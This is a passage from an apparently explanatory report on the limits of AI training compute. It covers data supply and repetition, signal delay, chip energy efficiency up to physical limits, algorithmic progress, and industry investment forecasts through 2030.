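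- Developers could spread a model's experts over several racks instead of running the racks as a pipeline, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its V3 model. This would loosen the limit from memory. Nesov doubts that it would be fast enough for models of 400 trillion parameters or more.
- The largest models might be sparser than he assumes. His answer is that sparser models need more data, so high sparsity helps less when data is short. The objector partly accepted this but noted that nobody outside the companies knows how much data they have.
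- One commenter says the Kyber rack will be late and won't ship with the Rubin Ultra chips it was designed for. If so, the 2028 limit would probably be closer to 83 trillion parameters than to 442 trillion, and the 240-trillion-parameter model would have to wait or run slowly.

The objection about sparsity matters most for the estimates of total parameters, because these are active parameters multiplied by an assumed 8 or 30. The estimates of active parameters are steadier, but they depend on how well developers can cope with a shortage of data.

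### How far the data stretches

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the supply of data would limit training runs in 2030 to between 6×10²⁸ and 2×10³² FLOP. The range is wide because almost every input is uncertain. Epoch AI put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens without duplicates. The usable amount could be as low as 100 trillion if developers rely on existing collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data. Images and video might add about 400 trillion, at 22 tokens for each picture or second of video. For the high end, Epoch AI assumed the stock doubles by 2030, filtering removes 80% of it and developers make ten passes over the rest.

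The result was equivalent to 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, and Epoch AI used the Chinchilla rule to convert this into compute. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the same data would support a twelfth as much compute, or roughly 5×10²⁷ to 2×10³¹ FLOP. Nesov expects training runs above the lower figure in 2027.

Repeating data is the cheapest remedy for a shortage of it, and research on repetition has moved quickly in 2026. The Chinchilla formula treats every token as new, even when it is repeated. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats this formula as one end of a range that also includes training limited by data or model size. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, adds a price for data to the calculation and finds that as data gets more expensive, developers should use less unique data and repeat it more.

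Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes through the same text to find the point at which repetition does harm. Each extra pass did more damage than the last, because the models began to memorise the text, and larger models did this sooner. In one test with 500 million different tokens and 2×10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes, while their own formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model predicted new text clearly better. It had roughly three times the parameters and a third of the passes, which is very close to Nesov's equal split.

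*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), published in October, points to a different division of compute between model size and passes over the data. With a fixed stock of text, the best model size and the best number of passes each grew roughly as the square root of compute. The number of tokens per parameter, counting repeats, stayed only a little below the best ratio for fresh data. If Nesov's 2028 run followed this pattern, it would make about four passes and train a model with about 4 trillion active parameters and around 120 trillion in total, half his figure.

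In the October experiments, extra compute made the model worse after five or six passes over the data, however the researchers divided it. If that held for Nesov's 200 trillion tokens and his ratio for sparse models, more compute would stop helping at around 3×10²⁸ to 5×10²⁸ FLOP, which is less than his 2029 model would use.

This extrapolates very far from those experiments, in which the best models had a few hundred million parameters and learned from at most 1.5 billion different tokens. Training methods can also change the limit. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameter values small, cut the harm from repetition by about 70%. Still, both studies suggest that ten passes, the top of Epoch AI's range, is optimistic.

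The other remedy is synthetic data, which AI models generate to train other models. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a developer can generate many solutions to a programming or mathematics problem and keep those that pass a test. In 2024 Epoch AI considered a case in which a new model is trained with ten times as much compute as the model generating its data. The older model could make up the difference in quality by reasoning step by step, using ten times the usual compute per token. Generating the whole dataset would then take about as much compute as training on it. A developer with a fixed compute budget could generate all the data it needed and have half the budget left for training, so by the square-root rule its model would have about 30% fewer parameters.

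Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its range because models trained heavily on other models' output can get worse, and because imperfect checks let errors through. At the time, nobody had shown that synthetic data worked for the main training of a leading model. Developers now spend part of their research budgets on generating data, so they evidently find it useful. It is much less clear how far synthetic data can replace human text in areas where answers are hard to check, and this accounts for most of the uncertainty about data above 10²⁹ FLOP.

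### How signal delay limits a single run

Even with unlimited data and chips, the time available for training would limit a model's size. The chips have to complete each training step, which processes one batch of tokens, before starting the next. Adding chips can only shorten a step so far, because signals take time to travel between chips and the model's layers have to run in order.

Epoch AI turned this into a limit on training compute. In a standard model, each layer needs eight matrix multiplications in sequence per training step, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. On the Nvidia servers of the time, which linked eight chips, starting a multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds and sharing the result took about 9.2. Each layer therefore took at least 110 microseconds per step, however many chips the developer had. Epoch AI rounded this up to 120.

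Larger batches mean fewer steps, but above a certain size the extra tokens add little because they mostly repeat information already in the batch. Epoch AI assumed a batch of 60 million tokens, the size OpenAI is rumoured to have reached with GPT-4.

With those figures, the largest model that a developer could train in nine months has about 700 trillion parameters. The arithmetic runs as follows:

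700 trillion parameters × 20 = 14 quadrillion tokens

14 quadrillion tokens ÷ 60 million per batch ≈ 233 million steps

9 months ÷ 233 million steps ≈ 0.1 seconds per step

0.1 seconds ÷ 120 microseconds per layer ≈ 850 layers

Epoch AI assumes that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the parameter count. A bigger model would have more layers and need more tokens, so it would take longer than nine months to train. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the 700-trillion-parameter model takes about 6×10³¹ FLOP.

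A cluster that large would have to split each multiplication among many servers. Epoch AI calculated that this raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to about 7×10³⁰ FLOP. Larger models may be able to use larger batches, which would raise the limit again. Allowing for these uncertainties, Epoch AI ultimately put the limit between 3×10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

Since the time for a run grows with the number of steps and the number of layers, the limit on compute rises as the power 1.5 of run length and batch size, and falls as the same power of delay. Halving the delay or doubling the batch would therefore raise the limit about 2.8-fold. Nvidia now links 72 chips in a rack instead of eight in a server, which is one of the improvements Epoch AI suggested. Sparsity lowers the limit because, at 240 tokens per active parameter, a run using a given amount of compute needs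 about 3.5 times as many tokens as under the Chinchilla rule, and so 3.5 times as many steps with the same batch. Even so, the limit is so far above today's runs that a planetary commitment would reach it long before private companies do.

Training across several sites is limited by how quickly they can exchange data. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model in more than one data centre, so the method works. The delay over long distances is small, but at each training step the sites must exchange an adjustment for every parameter. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, Epoch AI calculated that one exchange through a single high-end network switch would take about five seconds, which would limit a 300-day run to 3×10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can install many switches and more optical fibre, and Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 petabits (million billion bits) a second by 2030, enough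 for runs of 3×10²⁹ to 2×10³¹ FLOP.

Those figures assume models in which every parameter is active. Sparse models have far more parameters for the same compute, and nearly every expert is used over a whole batch, so the sites have to exchange results for nearly all the parameters. Nesov's 2031 model would need about 13 million steps with batches of 60 million tokens. Over Epoch AI's 2030 links, each exchange would take between one and six seconds. The exchanges alone would take at least five and a half months, but Nesov allows only three months for the whole run. To train such a model at several sites, a developer would need larger batches, faster links or a method that exchanges results less often. A government that pooled chips from across a country would face the same choice.

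### Hardware for models of 10¹⁵ parameters and more

In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine what it would take to run models with a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters and models a thousand times larger. A quadrillion is about a hundred times as many parameters as the largest models of 2026 probably have. A model with 10¹⁸ parameters of 8 bits each takes up an exabyte (a billion gigabytes). In today's densest flash memory, it would cover about 250 square metres. Reading it once at a trillion bits a second would take 90 days.

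One proposal is to build the parameters into the hardware so that the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. Companies have begun to try a simple version. The start-up Taalas has made a chip, the HC1, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 permanently wired into its circuits. It reportedly runs about ten times as fast as an ordinary AI chip and uses about a tenth of the power. The chip still has to move other data, such as the record of the conversation.

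Wright and colleagues would go much further and use a physical process to do the calculation. In their main example, a manufacturer makes a long glass tube in which each spot stores a parameter as a tiny variation in how strongly it bends light. A pulse of light carries the input in at one end, interacts with the glass and carries the answer out at the other.

| | 10¹⁵ parameters | 10¹⁸ parameters |
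|---|---|---|
| Glass tube | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m |
| Energy per pass, glass | About 1 millijoule | About 10 millijoules |
| Energy per pass, ordinary chips | About 1 kilojoule | About 1 megajoule |
| Time per pass, glass | About 1 microsecond | About 10 microseconds |
| Time per pass, ordinary chips | About 25 milliseconds | About 25 milliseconds |

Nobody has built such a tube, and Wright and colleagues call their numbers physics calculations, not engineering designs. They warn that their costs for the surrounding lasers, detectors and electronics are guesses that could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Their comparison also assumes that ordinary chips use every parameter on every pass. At a sparsity of 30, the chips would do a thirtieth of that arithmetic, and the energy gap would narrow but remain enormous.

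A model with 10¹⁵ parameters may not need such exotic hardware. If Nesov is right about Nvidia's plans, groups of ordinary racks could serve one by about 2029. Fixed hardware would make a bigger difference at 10¹⁸ parameters, where memory and reading time become prohibitive.

The glass would not help with training, though. Training changes the parameters millions of times, so a developer would have to train the model on ordinary chips before manufacturing the glass. Liu estimates that training takes about four times as much memory as storing the finished model. Training a model with 10¹⁵ parameters takes 1.2×10³² FLOP under the Chinchilla rule, or about 1.6×10³⁰ FLOP at a sparsity of 30 with 240 tokens per active parameter. For 10¹⁸ parameters, the figures are 1.2×10³⁸ and 1.6×10³⁶ FLOP. Even the lower of these two is thousands of times Epoch AI's highest estimate for either the data limit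 or the delay limit.

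## How much more efficient can hardware and algorithms become?

A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would be about 2,000 times as large as Grok 4's. At 10¹² useful FLOP per joule, the efficiency in the worked example above, it would draw about 116 gigawatts for 100 days. All American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts of electricity in 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). With hardware a hundred times as efficient, the same run would need about 1.2 gigawatts, less than one data centre that Meta expects to open by early 2028.

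### Useful FLOP per joule today

Nvidia publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its new Rubin chips. Dividing the advertised speeds by the power gives the first column of figures below. The other two columns are closer to what a training run would get.

| Number format | Advertised peak (FLOP per joule) | At 35% utilisation | At 35% utilisation, with typical overheads |
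|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6×10¹² | 5.6×10¹¹ | 2.4–3.1×10¹¹ |
| 8-bit | 7×10¹² | 2.5×10¹² | 1.1–1.4×10¹² |
| 4-bit | 1.4×10¹³ | 4.9×10¹² | 2.1–2.7×10¹² |

The last column allows more power for everything besides the chips. Nvidia's 100 megawatts come to 2,500 watts per chip, but *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives the chip's rating as 1,800 to 2,300 watts, which leaves only 200 to 700 watts for servers, networking and cooling. Epoch AI usually multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover these, which would mean 4,500 to 5,750 watts per Rubin chip. New sites may need less than this, so the true figures probably lie between the last two columns.

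Nvidia also quotes a higher peak, 2×10¹³ FLOP per joule, for 4-bit inference. That figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

Number format makes the biggest difference to efficiency. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so each operation uses less energy but is less precise. EPRI notes that switching from 16 to 8 bits doubles efficiency in theory, but the gain could be smaller if training gets worse or utilisation falls. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer for scientific work, achieves only 5.9×10¹⁰ FLOP per joule because it uses 64-bit numbers.

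Sharma settles on 10¹² useful FLOP per joule for 2026. This figure is reasonable for 8-bit training on the newest chips. It is two to four times too high for 16-bit training, and probably too high for the world's chips as a whole, since most are older.

### Which past gains can continue?

Nvidia's chief scientist calculated in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) that the company's chips became 1,250 times as efficient at running AI models in 12 years. Their speed rose 5,000-fold over the same period, and he broke that gain down by cause.

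The largest gain, a factor of about 32, came from using shorter numbers, as chips moved from 32-bit formats to 4-bit ones. The length of each number has halved three times and can halve only twice more before it reaches a single bit.

Another factor of 12.5 came from instructions that each do more arithmetic. Fetching and decoding an instruction and the numbers it works on takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), twenty times the energy of one 16-bit multiplication and addition. Newer instructions multiply whole blocks of numbers, which has cut this overhead to as little as 16% of the energy of the arithmetic, so removing the rest would save little. Finer manufacturing contributed a factor of only three. The remaining gains came from skipping multiplications by zero and making chips larger.

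If shorter number formats raised efficiency by the same factor as speed, all other improvements together raised it about 39-fold in 12 years, or 36% a year. Measurements that keep the number format fixed give similar rates. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) compares leading chips at 16 bits, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, which lists work up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year. EPRI also cites a larger dataset of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, in which the rate was 26% a year.

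The newest chips fit the lower rate better. EPRI calculates that efficiency improved by 27% a year from the H100 to the B200. At 16 bits, a B200 performs about 2.2×10¹² FLOP per joule at its rated power, and Rubin performs between 1.7×10¹² and 2.2×10¹², so it is no improvement. Nvidia focused instead on speeding up calculations with shorter numbers. Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, whereas the H100 was twice as fast.

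Starting from 10¹² in 2026, the two rates lead to quite different efficiencies:

| Year | At 26% a year (useful FLOP per joule) | At 40% a year (useful FLOP per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.5×10¹² | 3.8×10¹² |
| 2035 | 8×10¹² | 2×10¹³ |
| 2040 | 2.5×10¹³ | 1.1×10¹⁴ |

A general move to 4-bit training could add up to another factor of two to either column.

Better-run data centres can also raise efficiency, but only up to a limit, because cooling and power losses can't fall below zero and utilisation can't exceed 100%. For a data centre that runs at 35% utilisation and draws 2.5 times its chips' rated power, reaching both limits would multiply useful efficiency by about seven.

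### The limit for conventional chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS circuits, in which transistors switch on and off by moving electric charge. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum energy efficiency of such chips. They found that the chips use energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them.

*Switching energy = energy per switch × switches per FLOP*

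A transistor needs enough energy to hold its state, or random heat will flip it. Ho and colleagues put the minimum between 3×10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and typically around a tenth of them switch at a time, so one operation takes at least 30 switches. The estimate ranges up to 3,000 because real chips also need control circuits.

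*Wire energy = capacitance per metre × wire length × wires per FLOP × voltage²*

A wire's capacitance is the charge it stores per volt. Capacitance per metre has barely changed in 15 years from about 2×10⁻¹⁰ farads, and Ho and colleagues allow for at most a tenfold reduction. They assume an average wire length of 12.5 to 190 nanometres and one wire for each switch. Voltage matters most because switching energy is proportional to its square. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and the estimate allows for 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

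With the middle value of every range, measured in factors of ten, the sum is

switching: 1.7×10⁻¹⁹ joules × 300 ≈ 5×10⁻¹⁷ joules

wires: 6.3×10⁻¹¹ × 4.9×10⁻⁸ × 300 × 0.06 ≈ 5.5×10⁻¹⁷ joules

At their middle values, the two energies add up to about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per FLOP, or nearly 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random combinations from the ranges. In most combinations, one of the two energies is much higher than its middle value and makes up most of the total, so their central estimate is lower, at 4.7×10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way.

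The 4.7×10¹⁵ limit is for 4-bit operations at full speed, with no losses outside the chip. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the limit is about 1.2×10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 2.9×10¹⁴ at 16. The 16-bit limit is 207 times the H100's peak. The 4-bit limit is almost 5,000 times today's useful efficiency of 10¹², but most of that difference comes from comparing a 4-bit peak with useful 8-bit work. If utilisation and overheads stayed as they are, useful efficiency would reach about 1.6×10¹⁴ at 8 bits and 6.6×10¹⁴ at 4 bits.

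The estimate is also optimistic about moving data, because it counts mainly the wires inside the arithmetic unit. Reading one bit from a chip's external memory now takes about 5 picojoules. At the limit, the energy needed to read one 4-bit number this way would be enough for about 90,000 operations. To approach the limit, memory would also have to improve enormously, or chips would have to reuse each number many thousands of times.

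A 207-fold improvement over the H100, which began shipping in late 2022, would take until about 2038 at 40% a year, or 2045 at 26%. Progress could slow well before then.

### The heat of erasing a bit

A more basic limit applies to any machine that discards information, whatever its parts. The physicist Rolf Landauer described it in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to a known state, say 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, so the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and they do so by absorbing heat. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum is

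kT ln 2 = 1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules

One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5×10²⁰ bits. Running the chip colder lowers the minimum, but the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

Converting this limit to FLOP requires assuming how many bits an operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases eight bits, and the other two allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

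Ordinary circuits discard far more than that. If each of the 30 to 3,000 switches in Ho and colleagues' 4-bit operation erased one bit, the limit would be between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Reliable storage takes another 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. Sharma does not convert the limit to FLOP and treats any comparison between the two as qualitative.

Reversible computing would avoid the limit by not erasing any information. Two numbers can't be recovered from their sum alone, but a circuit that keeps one of them along with the sum can work backwards to the other. It can then undo its intermediate steps and recover most of the electrical energy instead of turning it into heat. In principle, this removes any fixed minimum energy per operation, but the circuits have to switch slowly to save energy, so doing the same work in the same time would take more of them. Ho and colleagues leave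 such designs out of their estimate because they would require a substantial redesign of today's chips.

### How much of this is realistic?

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that the energy efficiency of chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude within current technology, and by about six in total if future technology approaches Landauer's limit. The estimate for current technology comes from Ho and colleagues. The six orders of magnitude are the gap between roughly 10¹³ FLOP per joule, an advertised peak for current chips, and 3×10¹⁹ near that limit. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note, and nobody has a design for hardware that would achieve most of this improvement.

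Even the first two are doubtful. In 2022 the semiconductor industry's roadmap projected that by 2037 the spacing of transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres, the voltage would be 0.6 volts, and wire capacitance would not fall. Assuming a mid-range 300 wires per operation, Ho and colleagues' formula then gives about 2.4×10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 4 bits, only 12 to 16 times Rubin's peak per watt of rated power. Dally likewise expected about another tenfold gain from hardware, through better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving data less.

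Lowering the voltage would make chips more efficient, but also slower. Nvidia's researchers built a tiny test chip that performs 9.6×10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule at 0.46 volts, on data in which half the numbers are zeros. Its clock speed ranges from 152 megahertz to 1,760 megahertz, depending on the voltage. A developer that ran its chips slowly would need several times as many to do the same work. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price, so running chips slowly makes sense only where power is very scarce.

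The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* predicts that progress in semiconductors will end in perhaps 30 years and that probably nothing will replace conventional chips. It argues that analog computers, which calculate with continuous signals, are too sensitive to temperature and manufacturing flaws, and that optical components are 10 to 100 times larger than transistors. Reversible computing might be worthwhile in space, where heat is hard to get rid of, but the post predicts much weaker benefits on Earth.

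Earlier predictions that progress would stop have a mixed record. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*, written soon after GPT-4's release, predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by about 2030 and warned that training compute could grow only threefold by then if memory speed kept to its old trend. Training compute has already grown 25-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Developers bought many more chips, and manufacturers made memory faster. A Rubin chip reads its memory at 19.2 terabytes a second, twelve times the speed of the A100 six years earlier.

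Another tenfold gain in efficiency therefore looks likely, and a hundredfold gain is possible if engineers beat the industry's roadmap by a wide margin. Anything beyond that depends on technology that doesn't yet exist in usable form.

### Better algorithms

A better training method gets more out of each FLOP, so it raises effective compute without raising the physical limit on how many FLOP chips can perform. EPRI notes that DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on standard tests with about a tenth of the training compute. Training it required around 3 megawatts of power, compared with 27 for Llama.

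Better methods can also make a smaller model sufficient. Dally describes an 8-billion-parameter model that Nvidia made by cutting down a larger one and training the result to imitate the original. That training used 0.4 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for a Llama 3 model, and the resulting model scored higher on general knowledge (69.5 against 65) and coding (36.2 against 28). But somebody had to train the larger model first, so this method still depends on big training runs.

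*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold a year from the fall in the prices companies charge customers for AI. These figures are similar but not directly comparable, because the first measures training compute, the second is a guess and the third is based on prices.

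A newer estimate, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is much lower, at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. Part of the gap may come from improvements that this comparison excludes, such as better data or a better balance between model size and data. Over ten years, 1.6-fold annual progress multiplies effective compute by about 110, compared with 59,000 for threefold progress.

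A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe progress, because an improvement can be worth more at one scale of compute than at another. A method that triples efficiency in a small test could have a much smaller or larger effect in a run of 10²⁹ FLOP. *GATE* uses a single rate, and its documentation acknowledges that this ignores the effect of scale.

Forethought estimates that software could eventually raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. It compares 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime of human learning with 10²⁹ FLOP to train a then-hypothetical GPT-6. If the two were equally capable per FLOP used to run them, the brain would learn five orders of magnitude more efficiently. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 more orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, could learn from much better material and have brains that evolution never optimised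 for this. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Each step is open to question:

- The first five orders of magnitude depend on the figure for GPT-6. If a model trained with Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP were as capable as Forethought imagined GPT-6 to be, the gap would shrink to less than three.
- A lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP implies that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Sharma finds estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. At the top of that range, people would need 10²⁶ FLOP to learn what they know, and the gap would shrink by two orders of magnitude.
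- A lifetime total leaves out evolution, which may have built much of what people need for learning into the brain before birth.
- The last 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are largely judgement, and the range alone spans a factor of a million.

There is probably still a lot of room for better algorithms, since people learn from far less text than any language model does. But the estimate of 12 orders of magnitude is too rough to plan around. Even if it were right, reaching it would take 25 years with efficiency tripling every year, and nearly 60 years with efficiency growing 1.6-fold a year.

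### Why efficiency hasn't reduced energy use

When something gets cheaper, people usually use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Energy use equals computation divided by efficiency, so it rises whenever computation grows faster than efficiency.

That has happened with AI. Training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year, while chips improve by 26% to 40% a year. Ostrovsky finds that larger models and greater demand have outweighed the savings from better hardware and software. ChatGPT had 50 million weekly users in 2023 and roughly a billion by June 2026. Sharma cites a figure of about 415 terawatt-hours for the electricity used by the world's data centres in 2024. *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (Our World in Data, 2026) gives about 485 terawatt-hours for 2025.

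Cheaper computation can also lead each user to do more with it. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* notes that the energy per query is falling rapidly while new kinds of work raise the number of tokens. The biggest change is the spread of agents, which work through long tasks on their own. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, one user counted 1,138 prompts and 3.2 billion tokens over eight weeks. The usual figures for a chatbot prompt would put the energy used at about 0.3 kilowatt-hours, but estimates based on tokens ranged from roughly 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt from Rubin as from its previous racks, but also expects agents to use up to 15 times as many tokens as older applications. If both increases reached their maximum, a customer would use 50% more energy.

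None of this proves that efficiency caused the growth. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so a lower power bill gives a company little reason to expand, and demand would probably have grown quickly anyway. Better algorithms give a company more reason to expand because they also save on chips. After DeepSeek showed in early 2025 how cheaply it could train a good model, every large American cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI spending, according to EPRI.

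The rebound is easiest to see where power is the tightest limit, because developers there use any efficiency gain to do more computing. Across a whole economy, power use can keep rising until chips, money or demand run out, or eventually until the planet can't radiate the heat away.

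## How far can private investment carry AI compute?

Nine companies own much of the world's AI hardware: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. In October 2026 the market-research firm TrendForce forecast that their combined capital spending would reach $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). These sums are about 0.8% and 1.2% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year.

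Forecasts of spending in 2026 have risen all year. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) forecast capital expenditure of $830 billion, up from the roughly $750 billion implied by its previous forecast. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's average forecast of the year's AI spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

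Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all nine companies also buy ordinary servers. But the combined total leaves out other big buyers, such as SpaceXAI. The research firm Dell'Oro expects worldwide spending on data centres of every kind to exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that AI spending alone was approaching $1 trillion a year, so AI probably accounts for most of that spending.

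Some of the growth pays for higher prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that revenue from AI servers will rise from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number shipped grows only 36%. The average server would then cost about 40% more, partly because it would be faster, but also because memory has become much more expensive. TrendForce figures reported in Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) imply that by the end of 2026 the main type of server memory will cost about six times as much as in mid-2025.

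TrendForce also expects memory to take 68% of the nine companies' capital expenditure in 2027, which looks too high. That share would be about $940 billion under TrendForce's August spending forecast, while Gartner (2026) expects the whole world to spend just over $1 trillion on memory that year, including memory in phones and laptops. Even if the share is lower, a company that spends 60% more in 2027 may not get 60% more servers.

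### What the forecasts for 2030 assumed

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's training compute, would be feasible by 2030. The forecast covered what the industry could physically build, but not whether anyone would pay for it.

To estimate the power such a run would need, Epoch AI started from the 27 megawatts behind Llama 3.1 405B. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but three changes would hold down its power draw:

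- Chips would become four times as efficient.
- Training would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles efficiency.
- Runs would last three times as long.

Together these divide the power by 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

Epoch AI then asked where a developer could find 6 gigawatts. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which would reach about 90 gigawatts by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Websites, ordinary cloud computing and other uses would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If one developer could put 26% of AI capacity into a single run, as guessed earlier, that run would have about 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI's full range was 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP.

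Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first and chips second. It expected that manufacturers could supply one run with about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030 (range 20 million to 400 million), enough for 9×10²⁹ FLOP. Most of the range of its estimates for both data and signal delay would also allow a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast has held up well so far, though its power estimate now looks low. Epoch AI expected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. By 2026, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, already had about 1.1 gigawatts, at a capital cost of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. In September, Epoch AI calculated that the record for a single site's power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the first 5-gigawatt site would open in early 2028.

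Companies' total capacity has grown just as fast. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If it reaches 12 gigawatts and uses half for one training run, it will have the 6 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected a developer to need in 2030.

The size of training runs is harder to check because the public data stop at Grok 4. If the largest run has grown four- to fivefold a year since July 2025 and continues to do so, it will reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2029.

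Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, predicts that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models when it was written. Starting from Grok 4, that would be 5×10²⁹ FLOP. The computing cluster would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI found no single compelling reason for the trend to break before 2030, but listed some credible ones, such as a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, or shortages of chips and energy.

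By the same report's figures, a leading run used about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity, training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, and capacity was growing 2.3-fold. At those rates, a run of the same length would need 40% to 120% of all the AI chips in the world after five years. Capacity has since grown faster, roughly tripling in 2025, so the largest runs would take a little longer to use up the world's supply.

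In a separate forecast from August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI expected the largest training run to draw 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The 2030 range is wide because small differences in annual growth compound over five years. They assumed that each year compute grows 4.2-fold, hardware efficiency improves by 33% to 52%, and runs become 10% to 20% longer. They also expected AI's total power capacity in the United States to rise from 5 gigawatts to more than 50, compared with 30 in the 2024 forecast.

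The projections above put efficiency in 2030 at 2.5×10¹² to 3.8×10¹² useful FLOP per joule. Over 100 days, 4 gigawatts at the lower efficiency would give 9×10²⁸ FLOP, and 16 gigawatts at the higher one would give 5×10²⁹.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, is more cautious about how much can be built. Its November 2026 outlook projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, and that AI will account for three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI would then draw an average of about 44 gigawatts more worldwide than in 2025. A 4-gigawatt run would use about a tenth of those extra gigawatts, which is easy to imagine, but a 16-gigawatt run would use more than a third.

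The IEA expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to hold back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA doesn't expect developers to build them all.

Together, these forecasts suggest that the industry can physically support a run of 10²⁹ to 5×10²⁹ FLOP around 2030. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. A 6-gigawatt cluster would cost about $200 billion at New Carlisle's price per gigawatt and $300 billion at Huang's. The nine cloud companies expect to spend at least five times as much in 2027.

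### Can revenue catch up with spending?

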